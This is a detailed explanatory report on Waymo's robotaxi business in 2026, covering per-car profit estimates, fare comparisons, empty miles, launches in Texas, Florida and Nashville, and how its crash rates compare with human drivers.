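Small changes in some of these numbers would wipe out the profit or multiply it. Others barely matter.

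| Change to one input, with the rest held constant | Yearly profit per car |
|---|---|
| None | $22,000 |
| Revenue of $18 a ride | $60,000 |
| Depreciation of $25,000, the estimate for an Ojai | $41,000 |
| No remote assistance | $27,000 |
| Insurance costs double | $14,000 |
| 20 rides a day | $2,000 |

Revenue per ride is the most important input and one of the least certain. The two estimates differ by $4.35, which is more than the profit on a ride.

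The number of rides matters almost as much, because a parked car still loses value and needs insurance. Losing four rides a day would remove nearly all the profit, although Waymo would save a little on charging and cleaning. Adding rides is hard because a car can carry only one party at a time and few people want a taxi at four in the morning.

As the fleet grows, it will be even harder to keep each car at 24 rides a day. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and at that rate they would need 3.4 million rides a week, almost seven times as many as Waymo provided in February 2026.

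More optimistic calculations usually assume that each car makes more trips a day. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, a $125,000 robotaxi can pay for itself in a year if it makes 30 trips a day, which requires each trip to leave more than $11 after running costs. The Jaguar in the example leaves about $7.50 per trip, so it would take about two years and eight months to recover its $175,000 price.

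These figures exclude interest. On Waymo's $5 billion loan, the 5.25-point margin alone comes to more than $260 million a year. That is about $13,000 per car for a fleet of 20,000, or more than half the example's profit, and about $66,000 per car for the 4,000 cars Waymo had in October.

### How do the fares compare with Uber's and Lyft's?

Waymo rides still cost more than those of its human-driven rivals in the latest fare comparison, which is almost a year old and covers only the San Francisco Bay Area. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, simulated more than 94,000 ride requests there between November 27, 2025, and January 1, 2026. Average fares were $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber*. The article also reports that the gap had been narrowing.

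Waymo therefore quoted prices 13 percent higher than Uber's and 27 percent higher than Lyft's. A rider who tips an Uber driver 13 percent would pay about the same for either service. Someone who saw a high Waymo price could have taken a Lyft instead, which may be another reason Waymo's estimated revenue per ride is so much lower than its quoted prices.

Tesla charged less than half as much as any of the three, but its cars still had a safety driver (Obi, 2026). High utilization and lower labor costs could eventually make robotaxis the cheapest option (Axios, *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*, 2026).

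At the costs in the example, Waymo could not afford a price war. If it cut its prices by $2.22 a ride to match Uber's average, it would keep about 30 cents of its $2.50 profit. If it matched Lyft's average, it would lose about $1.70 a ride. Lower prices would attract more riders, but the extra riders would help only if the cars had time to carry them and each ride still brought in more than it cost.

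In June 2026 Waymo introduced a second source of revenue, a $29.99-a-month membership called Waymo Premier. Members get priority matching, free cancellations and a 10 percent credit, according to *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026). At first, only invited riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix could join.

The membership alone is unlikely to change the economics much. A member who spends $300 a month, or about 15 rides at Obi's average price, earns the fee back in credits. Waymo gains from such a customer only if the membership leads them to ride more, ideally when cars would otherwise be empty.

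### Why is Waymo replacing the Jaguar?

A cheaper car is the improvement Waymo can most easily control. The Ojai carries Waymo's sixth-generation system, which has fewer sensors, and became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on August 19, 2026, according to Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. Riders in those cities may get either an Ojai or a Jaguar. ChinaTechNews (2026) reported that about 300 Ojais were then in commercial service and that Waymo planned to take them to Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego later in the year.

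Nobody outside the company knows how much the Ojai saves. Live in the Future puts the car's depreciation at $25,000 a year, which implies a price of $100,000 with all the equipment. Sacra estimates that a fully equipped Waymo car costs $80,000 or more. FutureSearch also calculates that a $32,000 car would pay for itself in three or four months. That price is hard to reconcile with the other estimates unless it excludes some of the equipment or installation.

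It Can Think's *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* predicts a profit of about $75,000 on each new car in its first year. It assumes that a Jaguar costs $150,000 and roughly breaks even. If most of the predicted profit comes from the new car's lower purchase price, counting it all in one year is misleading. Spread over four years, it comes to about $19,000 a year, which matches the saving implied by Live in the Future. It Can Think also warns that tariffs could raise the car's price "by a lot" and that the cost of fitting Waymo's equipment is unknown.

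The savings applied to only a small part of the fleet by autumn. Even if additions since August had brought the number of Ojais to 300, they would have made up less than 8 percent of Waymo's 4,000 cars in October. Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of December, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). To reach that target, it would have had to add about 55 cars a day from the date of that report.

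Zeekr, a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the Ojai in Ningbo, China, and ships it unfinished to Mesa, Arizona, where workers install Waymo's sensors.

Critics in Congress still object to Waymo's use of Chinese-made vehicles, even though the cars are finished in Arizona. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno told Waymo's chief safety officer that it "seems like you're getting in bed with China." Moreno and Senator Elissa Slotkin then introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026, which would ban imports of vehicles with Chinese links, according to FutureSearch. The Ojai would be an obvious target because its base vehicle comes from China, whoever installs the sensors.

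Waymo is also working with two other carmakers. Sacra describes Waymo's partnership with South Korea's Hyundai as a way to get cheaper base vehicles. The partnership would also reduce the damage from a ban on Chinese vehicles. With Toyota, Waymo is developing a robotaxi version of the bZ4X, an electric SUV. *Waymo Is Turning Toyota's Electric SUV Into A Driverless Robotaxi* (Furlong, 2026) reports that the companies will test it in Japan in 2027 before using it in other major markets. That is probably too late for the Toyota to supply many of the 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add by the end of 2027, so in the near term Waymo needs the Ojai, the Hyundai or both.

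### Why are so many miles empty?

Even with a cheaper car, Waymo earns nothing on miles driven without a passenger. Hubbard found in the CPUC's data that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California were empty from July to September 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. The share of miles with a passenger had earlier risen from 45 percent to about 58 percent as the service matured, so Waymo lost about half of that gain in three months.

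The cars drove about 5.1 million more miles than in the previous quarter, and about 4.4 million of those were empty. Some empty driving is unavoidable because a car has to reach its next rider, but miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent. If the distance driven to pickups stayed about the same, as the number of rides nearly did, cars with no ride assigned drove about 13 million of the quarter's 16 million empty miles and accounted for nearly all of the increase.

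Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. Rides did fall from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, before reaching a record in September. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the average trip lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, so passengers traveled slightly farther in total than in the spring despite taking fewer rides. If the cars had driven no more empty miles than in the previous quarter, the empty share would have dropped to about 40 percent.

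Waymo's national fleet grew by a third between February and October. Any surplus cars could have added those empty miles by circulating while they waited for customers, but Waymo can also park them.

Preparing to expand explains the unassigned miles more directly, because Waymo has to map and test a new zone before it can carry riders there. In mid-August the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion across much of the state, and the area in its filing grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. In late October Waymo was adding zones in Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area, part of nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial because the public data do not show where Waymo drove the empty miles.

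The freeway pause is a weaker explanation. Waymo stopped using freeways more than two months before it began returning to them at the end of July, so the pause affected at least a month of each quarter, yet the empty share was much lower in the spring. Hubbard suggests that cars may have been badly distributed while only part of the freeway network was back in use. That is possible, but only if the gradual return caused more empty driving than the full pause did.

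Expansion is therefore the most likely explanation, though surplus cars probably contributed. Later data could distinguish the two. The share should fall as people in the new zones start to ride if Waymo was preparing to expand, but it could stay high for as long as the fleet grows faster than demand if Waymo had too many cars. The figures for October to December will be hard to interpret because Waymo left the freeways again in November.

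The direct cost of the 4.4 million extra empty miles was modest. At about 60 cents a mile for charging, cleaning and repairs, as in the Jaguar example, they would have cost about $2.6 million. At the full $1.40 a mile, they would have cost about $6 million. The lost time may matter more if those cars could have been carrying passengers.

### What do Alphabet's results show?

Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a segment called Other Bets, which also includes GFiber and several smaller businesses. Hong reported that Other Bets took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, 8 percent more than a year earlier and 0.29 percent of Alphabet's sales. The segment's operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion.

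Alphabet does not break out Waymo's share of either figure. It says only that the segment's revenue comes primarily from "autonomous transportation services and internet services." Waymo's California rides give a rough minimum for its revenue. The company sold 4.08 million rides there that quarter, which would have brought in $56 million at $13.65 each or $73 million at $18. That would be 15 to 20 percent of the segment's revenue.

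Revenue for the whole segment rose by about $28 million in a year. Waymo gave about 1.4 million more rides in California than in the same quarter of 2025, which alone should have added $19 million to $25 million, and it had also opened in many other cities. Unless Waymo was earning much less per ride than estimated, revenue from the rest of the segment probably stagnated or fell. Waymo's revenue should be easier to estimate once Alphabet gives up control of GFiber.

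The loss is an even worse guide to the cost of a ride. If all of it belonged to Waymo, and Waymo was still giving 500,000 rides a week, the loss would be about $315 a ride. That is far more than electricity, cleaning and depreciation could plausibly cost, so most of the money must go to things that don't depend directly on the number of rides, such as engineering, preparing new cities and Alphabet's other businesses.

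But Waymo as a whole loses money. The sources who spoke to Octus before the October loan described losses that exclude depreciation, so Waymo would have been losing money even if its cars had been free.

A larger fleet would help, because Waymo can use the same software in every car. But if each car contributed $22,000 a year, 20,000 cars would contribute only $440 million. With the cheaper Ojai and revenue of $18 a ride, each car would contribute about $79,000 a year, and the fleet $1.6 billion. Other Bets lost more than that in one quarter. Waymo's share of that loss may be much smaller, but to make the service profitable, the company probably needs more income from each car and a fleet that grows much faster than its spending on engineers and new cities.

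## What opened in Texas, Florida and Nashville in February 2026?

On February 24, 2026, Waymo gave its first public rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, but only to people it had invited. It was also operating cars without human drivers in Nashville that month, but the public could not ride in them until April. By the middle of October, anyone could order a Waymo in all five cities.

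### Four cities in one day

This was Waymo's first public opening in several cities at once, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). Tens of thousands of people in the four cities had already downloaded the app. Waymo invited some of them that day, said it would keep adding others, and promised to open the service to everyone later in the year.

The fleets were too small for an open launch. Houston started with dozens of cars, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026). At Waymo's average of 24 rides per car per day, fifty cars could give 1,200 rides a day, too few for thousands of curious people.

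The service areas were also small, ranging from about 25 to 60 square miles, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Opens Driverless Rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando*, which put Dallas at about 50. San Antonio's was 60, according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026). Houston's, inside the I-610 loop, was probably the smallest, at about 25 square miles, or about 4 percent of the city's land. Waymo told Axios that Houston's area was the "right size for us to begin our offering." Austin's had grown to 140 square miles by then, from 37 when it opened a year earlier.

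Robotaxis had already operated in Texas. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had briefly offered rides in Houston before GM shut the service down. Uber and Avride had been running robotaxis in Dallas since December 2025, but with a safety driver in each car, according to Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dallas*.

The mayors of Dallas and Orlando welcomed Waymo in its announcement. For Houston and San Antonio, Waymo quoted a city council member and the chamber of commerce instead. No city had to approve the launch, because Texas and Florida regulate driverless cars at the state level.

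### Which ten markets did Waymo count?

Before February 24, Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio riders can now hail self-driving Waymo robotaxis*. The other four of its ten markets were Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.

Waymo counts a city as a market once the first members of the public take driverless rides there, even if everyone else is still on a waiting list. Orlando therefore counted in February, while Nashville became the 11th city in April, when its first public riders got in, according to TechCrunch.

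Waymo does not always count cities carefully. On July 8 it described "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and order a car. It had 11 markets, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio still had waiting lists, so only eight were open to anyone. The claim could be true only if Waymo counted cities within a market separately, such as San Francisco and San Jose.

### How does Waymo enter a city?

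Before Waymo carries passengers in a new city, it maps the streets and drives them with safety drivers aboard. If a car misreads an unusual intersection, the safety driver can brake, and engineers can use the recording to correct the software.

Waymo then removes the safety driver and runs the cars empty. A mistake at this stage can hurt people on the street, but not a passenger. Waymo's employees ride next, which reveals problems that don't arise with an empty car, such as stopping where a person can't safely get in. Waymo then opens the service to invited members of the public, and finally to everyone else.

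Houston went through these stages in about a year. Waymo was still testing there with safety drivers on November 18, 2025. That day it told a reporter that driverless testing would begin in Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and Orlando "over the coming weeks," according to Texas Public Radio (2025). Employees would ride during that testing, and public rides would begin in early 2026. Nashville went through the same stages on a different schedule.

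| Stage | Houston | Nashville |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with safety drivers | Under way by November 2025 | From March 2025 |
| Driverless testing and employee rides | Planned for the weeks after November 18, 2025 | Driverless from February 2026 |
| Invited riders | February 24, 2026 | April 2026 |
| Everyone | August 20, 2026 | By early July 2026 |

At most 14 weeks passed between the first driverless tests in the four cities and the first public rides. In Miami, where driverless testing began on November 18, it took just over nine weeks. Waymo could move this quickly because its system had already driven many millions of miles elsewhere, so the company had to check how it handled local streets and weather rather than teach it to drive.

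But a few dozen cars cannot drive very far in 14 weeks. If 50 cars each covered about 190 miles a day, the average for Waymo's fleet in February, they would drive roughly 930,000 miles in that time. That is enough to find a badly mapped intersection or a confusing lane marking. Crashes with serious injuries are so rare, though, that Waymo can't use this mileage to measure how often its cars cause them in that city, and has to rely on its record in other places.

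The stage with invited riders, by contrast, lets Waymo match the number of customers to the number of cars. The waiting list does little to protect other people on the road, because the cars are already driving strangers around in traffic. This stage lasted from seven weeks in Orlando to 33 in San Antonio. In San Diego, which Waymo opened later in the year, it lasted six weeks.

### How Nashville opened

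Waymo began testing in Nashville in March 2025, according to TTNews' *Lyft, Waymo to Offer Driverless Rides in Nashville in 2026*. On September 17 that year, it announced it would launch there with Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Lyft's shares rose more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis are coming to Nashville in 2026* (2025).

Lyft agreed that its subsidiary Flexdrive would provide what Lyft described as "end-to-end fleet management" from the start, including maintenance and the depot. Riders would at first have to use Waymo's app (Waymo, 2025), but later in 2026 Lyft would also offer the cars through its own.

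Waymo largely kept to its plan. Its cars were driving without safety drivers in February 2026 and carried their first invited riders two months later. The initial service area was 60 square miles (Waymo, 2026), and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that "dozens of vehicles" would serve it. By early July, Waymo had opened the service to everyone with its app.

Lyft started offering Waymo's cars on September 9, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*. Riders who order one of several standard Lyft ride types may get a Waymo instead of a human driver, at no extra charge. The service first covered central Nashville, including Downtown, Midtown and East Nashville, and Lyft said more rides would become available over the following weeks.

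EVwire explained that the Waymo and Lyft apps share one fleet, so a car can drop off a Waymo customer and pick up a Lyft customer next.

The Next Web calls Nashville the first market where two competing apps offer the same robotaxi fleet, but Phoenix may have been earlier. For nearly three years, until the two companies ended their partnership, riders there could get a Waymo through Uber as well as through Waymo's own app. Nashville is the first only if the two apps in Phoenix did not share one fleet in the same way.

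Waymo also grew faster in Nashville than in most of the cities it had opened earlier. By September it had more than 100 cars there, compared with a little over 50 each in Houston and Orlando. On September 22 Waymo began letting Nashville teenagers aged 13 to 17 ride alone if a parent links their accounts, within a 50-square-mile area smaller than the one for adults. The adult area grew to about 80 square miles at the end of October, according to Williams in *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas*. Lambert noted that riders could now get to the zoo.

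Waymo is still far short of the hundreds of cars it planned for Nashville. Lyft planned to open an 80,000-square-foot depot in October to prepare for a fleet that size. The depot would create more than 70 full-time jobs for technicians, operations leads and service coordinators.

Those jobs can make a small fleet expensive. If each worker costs $50,000 a year, 70 of them cost $3.5 million, or $35,000 a car for a fleet of 100. That is more than the $34,000 a year that the Jaguar example left for cleaning, repairs, depots and other costs. With 300 cars and the same staff, the cost would fall to less than $12,000 a car. The real figure depends on wages and on how many more people Lyft would need for a larger fleet, but Waymo and Lyft clearly have a reason to put more cars in the depot.

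### Who owns, maintains and dispatches the cars?

Depending on the market, Waymo offers rides through its own app, through Uber's, or through both its own and Lyft's. It supplies the cars and software in all three arrangements, which differ mainly in who finds the customers and who looks after the cars when they are not carrying passengers.

| | Waymo's app | Uber's app | Waymo's and Lyft's apps |
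|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Dallas, Miami | Austin, Atlanta | Nashville |
| Owner of the cars | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Bookings | Waymo | Uber | Waymo and Lyft |
| Matching cars with riders | Waymo | Uber | Both apps, from one fleet |
| Cleaning, charging and repairs | Avis in Dallas, Moove in Miami | Uber and its contractors | Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive |

Waymo may pay another company to run the depot even where it takes every booking itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo planned to launch in Dallas with Avis Budget Group, the car rental company, and in Miami with Moove, which manages fleets of electric vehicles. In Dallas, Avis runs the depot and keeps the cars charged, clean and in good repair, but it does not take bookings.

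This job suits a car rental company, which already cleans and inspects many cars between customers. Waymo would otherwise have to find a site and hire mechanics in every new city. Waymo said in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it was teaching its partners to operate autonomous fleets, using methods developed at dozens of its own sites.

Waymo gives up much more in its arrangement with Uber. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber decides which of its customers to offer a Waymo, and it manages the cleaning and repairs. Waymo remains responsible for how the cars drive. The arrangement made launching easy because Uber already had plenty of customers in both cities. But those customers open Uber's app and pay Uber, so most would probably stay with Uber if Waymo left.

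Waymo is ending Uber's exclusive rights in Austin and Atlanta and plans to launch its own app in both cities in 2028, according to The Next Web. Technical preparation is unlikely to explain the long wait, since Waymo could start from scratch in a city like Dallas and open to the whole public in less than a year. The date may come from its contract with Uber.

Nashville is a compromise between the two. Waymo has its own customers there, and Lyft can send riders to cars that would otherwise be idle. Four extra rides a day at $13.65 each would bring in about $20,000 a year per car, nearly as much as the estimated profit on a Jaguar. Lyft presumably keeps part of each fare, so Waymo would get less. Waymo could even lose money on the arrangement if many Lyft riders would otherwise have used Waymo's app.

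Uber and Lyft both work with Waymo and compete with it. In Dallas, where Waymo uses its own app, Uber offers Avride's robotaxis, and in February Lyft was planning its own robotaxi service. Fortune concluded in 2025 that Waymo was avoiding getting too close to any one company, and Uber and Lyft have been doing much the same.

### What happened to the four cities after February?

Waymo opened all four cities to everyone in 2026, as promised, though San Antonio did not open until October. The fleets remained small. Waymo does not regularly publish how many cars it has in each city, but Bloomberg compiled figures for September 1, which *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduces.

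| | Orlando | Dallas | Houston | San Antonio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened to everyone | April 15 | August 4 | August 20 | October 14 |
| Days by invitation only | 50 | 161 | 177 | 232 |
| Cars on September 1 | Over 50 | 100 | Over 50 | Dozens |
| Service area on September 1, in square miles | 60 | 50 | 50 | Over 60 |

Together the four cities had perhaps 250 cars, 6 to 7 percent of a national fleet of at least 3,800. The Bay Area had more than 1,200. If the 250 cars were as busy as the average Waymo in February, they would have given about 42,000 rides a week. The launches raised the number of markets by two-thirds in one day, but six months later they still added little to the number of rides.

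The cars were also spread thinly. Dallas had two per square mile, Houston and Orlando had about one each, and San Antonio probably had fewer. Los Angeles had about seven, with more than 900 cars for a little over 120 square miles. When cars are sparse, the nearest free one is more likely to be several miles away, so riders wait longer and cars drive more empty miles to reach them. Waymo could solve this by adding cars, but only if there were enough riders to keep them busy.

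#### Orlando

Orlando and Miami were the first to open to everyone, on April 15. Waymo had carried more than 60,000 riders in Orlando by then, according to ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026).

That number is surprisingly high. Fifty cars each giving 24 rides a day would have completed 60,000 rides in the 50 days since the launch, an average of one per rider. Orlando may have had more cars, or busier ones. Waymo may also be counting friends who came along, or everyone it let into the app, whether or not they took a ride.

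Waymo did not explain why Orlando opened so much sooner than the Texas cities. Fleet size can't have been the reason, because Dallas had more cars in September and still opened almost four months later. Tourism may be part of the answer, since visitors on short trips can't spend weeks on a waiting list. Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) stressed that both "residents and visitors" could now order a car immediately.

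Waymo added 53 square miles to its Orlando service area on October 27, bringing it to 120, according to Attractions Magazine's *Waymo in Orlando expands to 120 square miles, adds more attractions* (2026). The expansion added City Hall and the Orlando Science Center. It still left out Walt Disney World and Orlando International Airport, so tourists couldn't use Waymo for two of the trips they are most likely to want. In February, Waymo had called both "important expansion areas."

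By December 3, Orlando was one of eight cities where teenagers could have Waymo accounts, according to Greenberg's *Orlando is now one of just 8 cities to launch Waymo* (2026).

#### Dallas and Houston

Dallas opened to everyone on August 4, after nearly 150,000 people had ridden there by invitation, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Even if 100 cars had run there from the first day, each giving 24 rides a day, those people could have taken an average of only two or three rides each. Most of them were probably trying the service out rather than commuting with it every day.

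Dallas had the largest fleet of the four. But in August its service area was still the same 50 square miles, from Northwest Highway in the north to the Bishop Arts District and parts of South Dallas, according to Dallas Innovates' *The Waitlist Is Over*. Waymo was testing driverless cars at the terminals of Dallas Love Field, the smaller of the city's two main airports, and was about to start testing them on freeways, which it described as the last step before offering freeway routes to the public. In November it took its cars off freeways throughout the country.

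In May, Waymo announced that it would expand in Houston and four other markets before the men's soccer World Cup. By September, Houston's service area was about 50 square miles, probably twice its original size.

More than 100,000 people had ridden with Waymo in Houston by the time it opened to everyone there on August 20. During the World Cup, which had ended a month earlier, the service was by invitation only. Visitors could use it if they had joined the list in time or traveled with someone who had, but a fan who downloaded the app at the airport had no guarantee of a ride. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) nevertheless calls the service "a premier way" for many World Cup visitors to get to and from matches in the city.

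#### San Antonio

San Antonio had one of the largest service areas at launch and the smallest fleet in September. It was the last of the four cities to open to everyone, on October 14, the same day as San Diego and Tampa, which had received their first public riders only six weeks before. Waymo gave no reason for the delay. A shortage of cars may partly explain it, since opening the app to everyone would have meant sharing a few dozen cars among many more people. But San Diego and Tampa also had only dozens of cars in September, so the shortage doesn't fully explain the delay.

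Waymo's San Antonio service included San Antonio International Airport from the day it opened to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) and CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides* (2026). Riders in Orlando still had no airport service. An airport can supply customers throughout the day, including people who have just arrived without a car. Airport trips also take up more of a small fleet's time, because a car that takes someone to the terminal may have a long drive back to its next passenger.

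None of the Texas cities was in the round of expansions that Waymo announced on October 27, which included Orlando and Nashville.

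## Do Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers?

On city streets, Waymo's cars almost certainly crash less than human drivers. Waymo's own figures, insurance claims and a study by outside researchers all suggest that its cars have far fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas. The size of the gap depends on which crashes are counted and which human drivers are used for comparison. There is much less evidence on deaths, freeways and the cities Waymo entered in 2026.

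When it announced the funding round in February 2026, Waymo claimed a 90 percent reduction in serious injury crashes over 127 million driverless miles. That total covers driving through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo has since updated the figure three times.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse |
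|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 million | 90% |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% |

*Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) quoted the 94 percent figure on September 15, nine days before Waymo replaced it.

The newest figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three crashes where 58 were expected. Those counts give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 99 percent for the reduction.

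The rise from 90 to 95 percent is only weak evidence that the cars are improving. Three serious crashes, with none after September 2025, would produce almost the same percentages, because the number of crashes would stay the same as mileage grew. Even if the risk per mile never changed, there would be about a one in ten chance of all three happening within the first 127 million miles.

Less severe crashes are more common and give a steadier result. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 82 percent fewer than the expected 1,024. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 percent below the expected number. Waymo had reported the same reduction in injury crashes in December 2025, before the mileage grew by more than half.

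### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal reporting rule for automated driving. It includes crashes of cars with no human driver aboard, whoever was at fault, even if another driver hit the Waymo at a red light. It excludes cases where nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police databases don't count those vehicles either.

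A crash counts as "serious injury or worse" only if a police report records that someone was killed or incapacitated. Waymo requests these reports from the police and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived before publication. Late reports could therefore change the result. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to about 90 percent.

To calculate how often people crash, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from state records, covering only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile makes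 Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for location, because people crash more often in dense neighborhoods and a taxi service spends much of its time there. It divides each county into small areas and weights each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If a tenth of Waymo's miles are in one area, that area's rate gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark.

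The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates, from police and insurance data and a national phone survey, that drivers don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. By that estimate, there are 100 injury crashes for every 68 reported, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. It doesn't make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

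The resulting benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82 percent lower. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may be wrong for particular cities.

### Waymo's published studies and the insurance claims

Waymo's researchers led the journal papers behind this method, so the company paid for most of the work. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues studied 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. Their 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

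Waymo has continued that breakdown, and its latest figures follow the same pattern.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's cars almost never run off the road or turn into someone's path. They have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers do, and these now make up nearly half of their injury crashes. That large share makes sense if other drivers cause most of these crashes, because a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

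Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring fault than a count of all crashes does, because they are made by other people who hold Waymo responsible. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, led a peer-reviewed study with Waymo that covered 3.8 million miles and compared claims against Waymo with a human-driver benchmark matched by zip code. Property damage claims against Waymo were 76 percent less frequent, and there were no bodily injury claims.

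A later study by researchers at Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo's advantage therefore can't come mainly from having newer cars.

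Swiss Re has a financial reason to estimate claims correctly, since insurers lose money when they underestimate them. But it conducted the study jointly with Waymo, whose cars the study assessed.

### What outside researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which IIHS paid for, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

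Waymo corrects the human figures for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor incidents from the robotaxi figures. They read the written account of every crash reported by self-driving companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining disputes. They kept doubtful cases in the count.

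Of the 736 crashes, 22 percent passed that test. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

Some of the more specific results are less certain. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on two crashes. They had three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, though the interval runs from 62 percent fewer to more than three times as many. In Waymo's larger and more recent count, its cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers.

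The method also depends on the companies' own accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the same kind of reports. The recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model recognized only 7 of them from the text. Many accounts also left out an injury, an airbag deployment or a police visit that the company had recorded elsewhere on the form.

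That could have led Teoh and colleagues to wrongly exclude some crashes. Records showed that police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes they judged too minor to report. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, and every crash involving police should have been counted, the reduction would shrink from 68 to about 44 percent. This assumption is harsh, since police may take more interest in a minor crash when nobody is driving the car.

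Jang also compared the mix of crash types in the reports of all US robotaxi operators with the mix in a national sample of human crashes, a test that doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage. The share of robotaxi crashes that involved a single vehicle was between a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on the definitions. Crashes from turning across another car's path also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times one struck them, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

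The mix of crash types can't establish how often crashes happen. But it is hard to see how overstating Waymo's mileage could produce this pattern, which matches the types of crashes Waymo reports avoiding.

The mileage data remain the weakest part of the evidence. Teoh and colleagues had to take them from Waymo, which publishes them voluntarily, and other operators publish little or nothing. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The institute wants NHTSA to require every company to report monthly mileage.

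### How much does the benchmark matter?

Waymo and IIHS agree on the size of the reduction in injury crashes, but they disagree widely about how often people have them.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars, through June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
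| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
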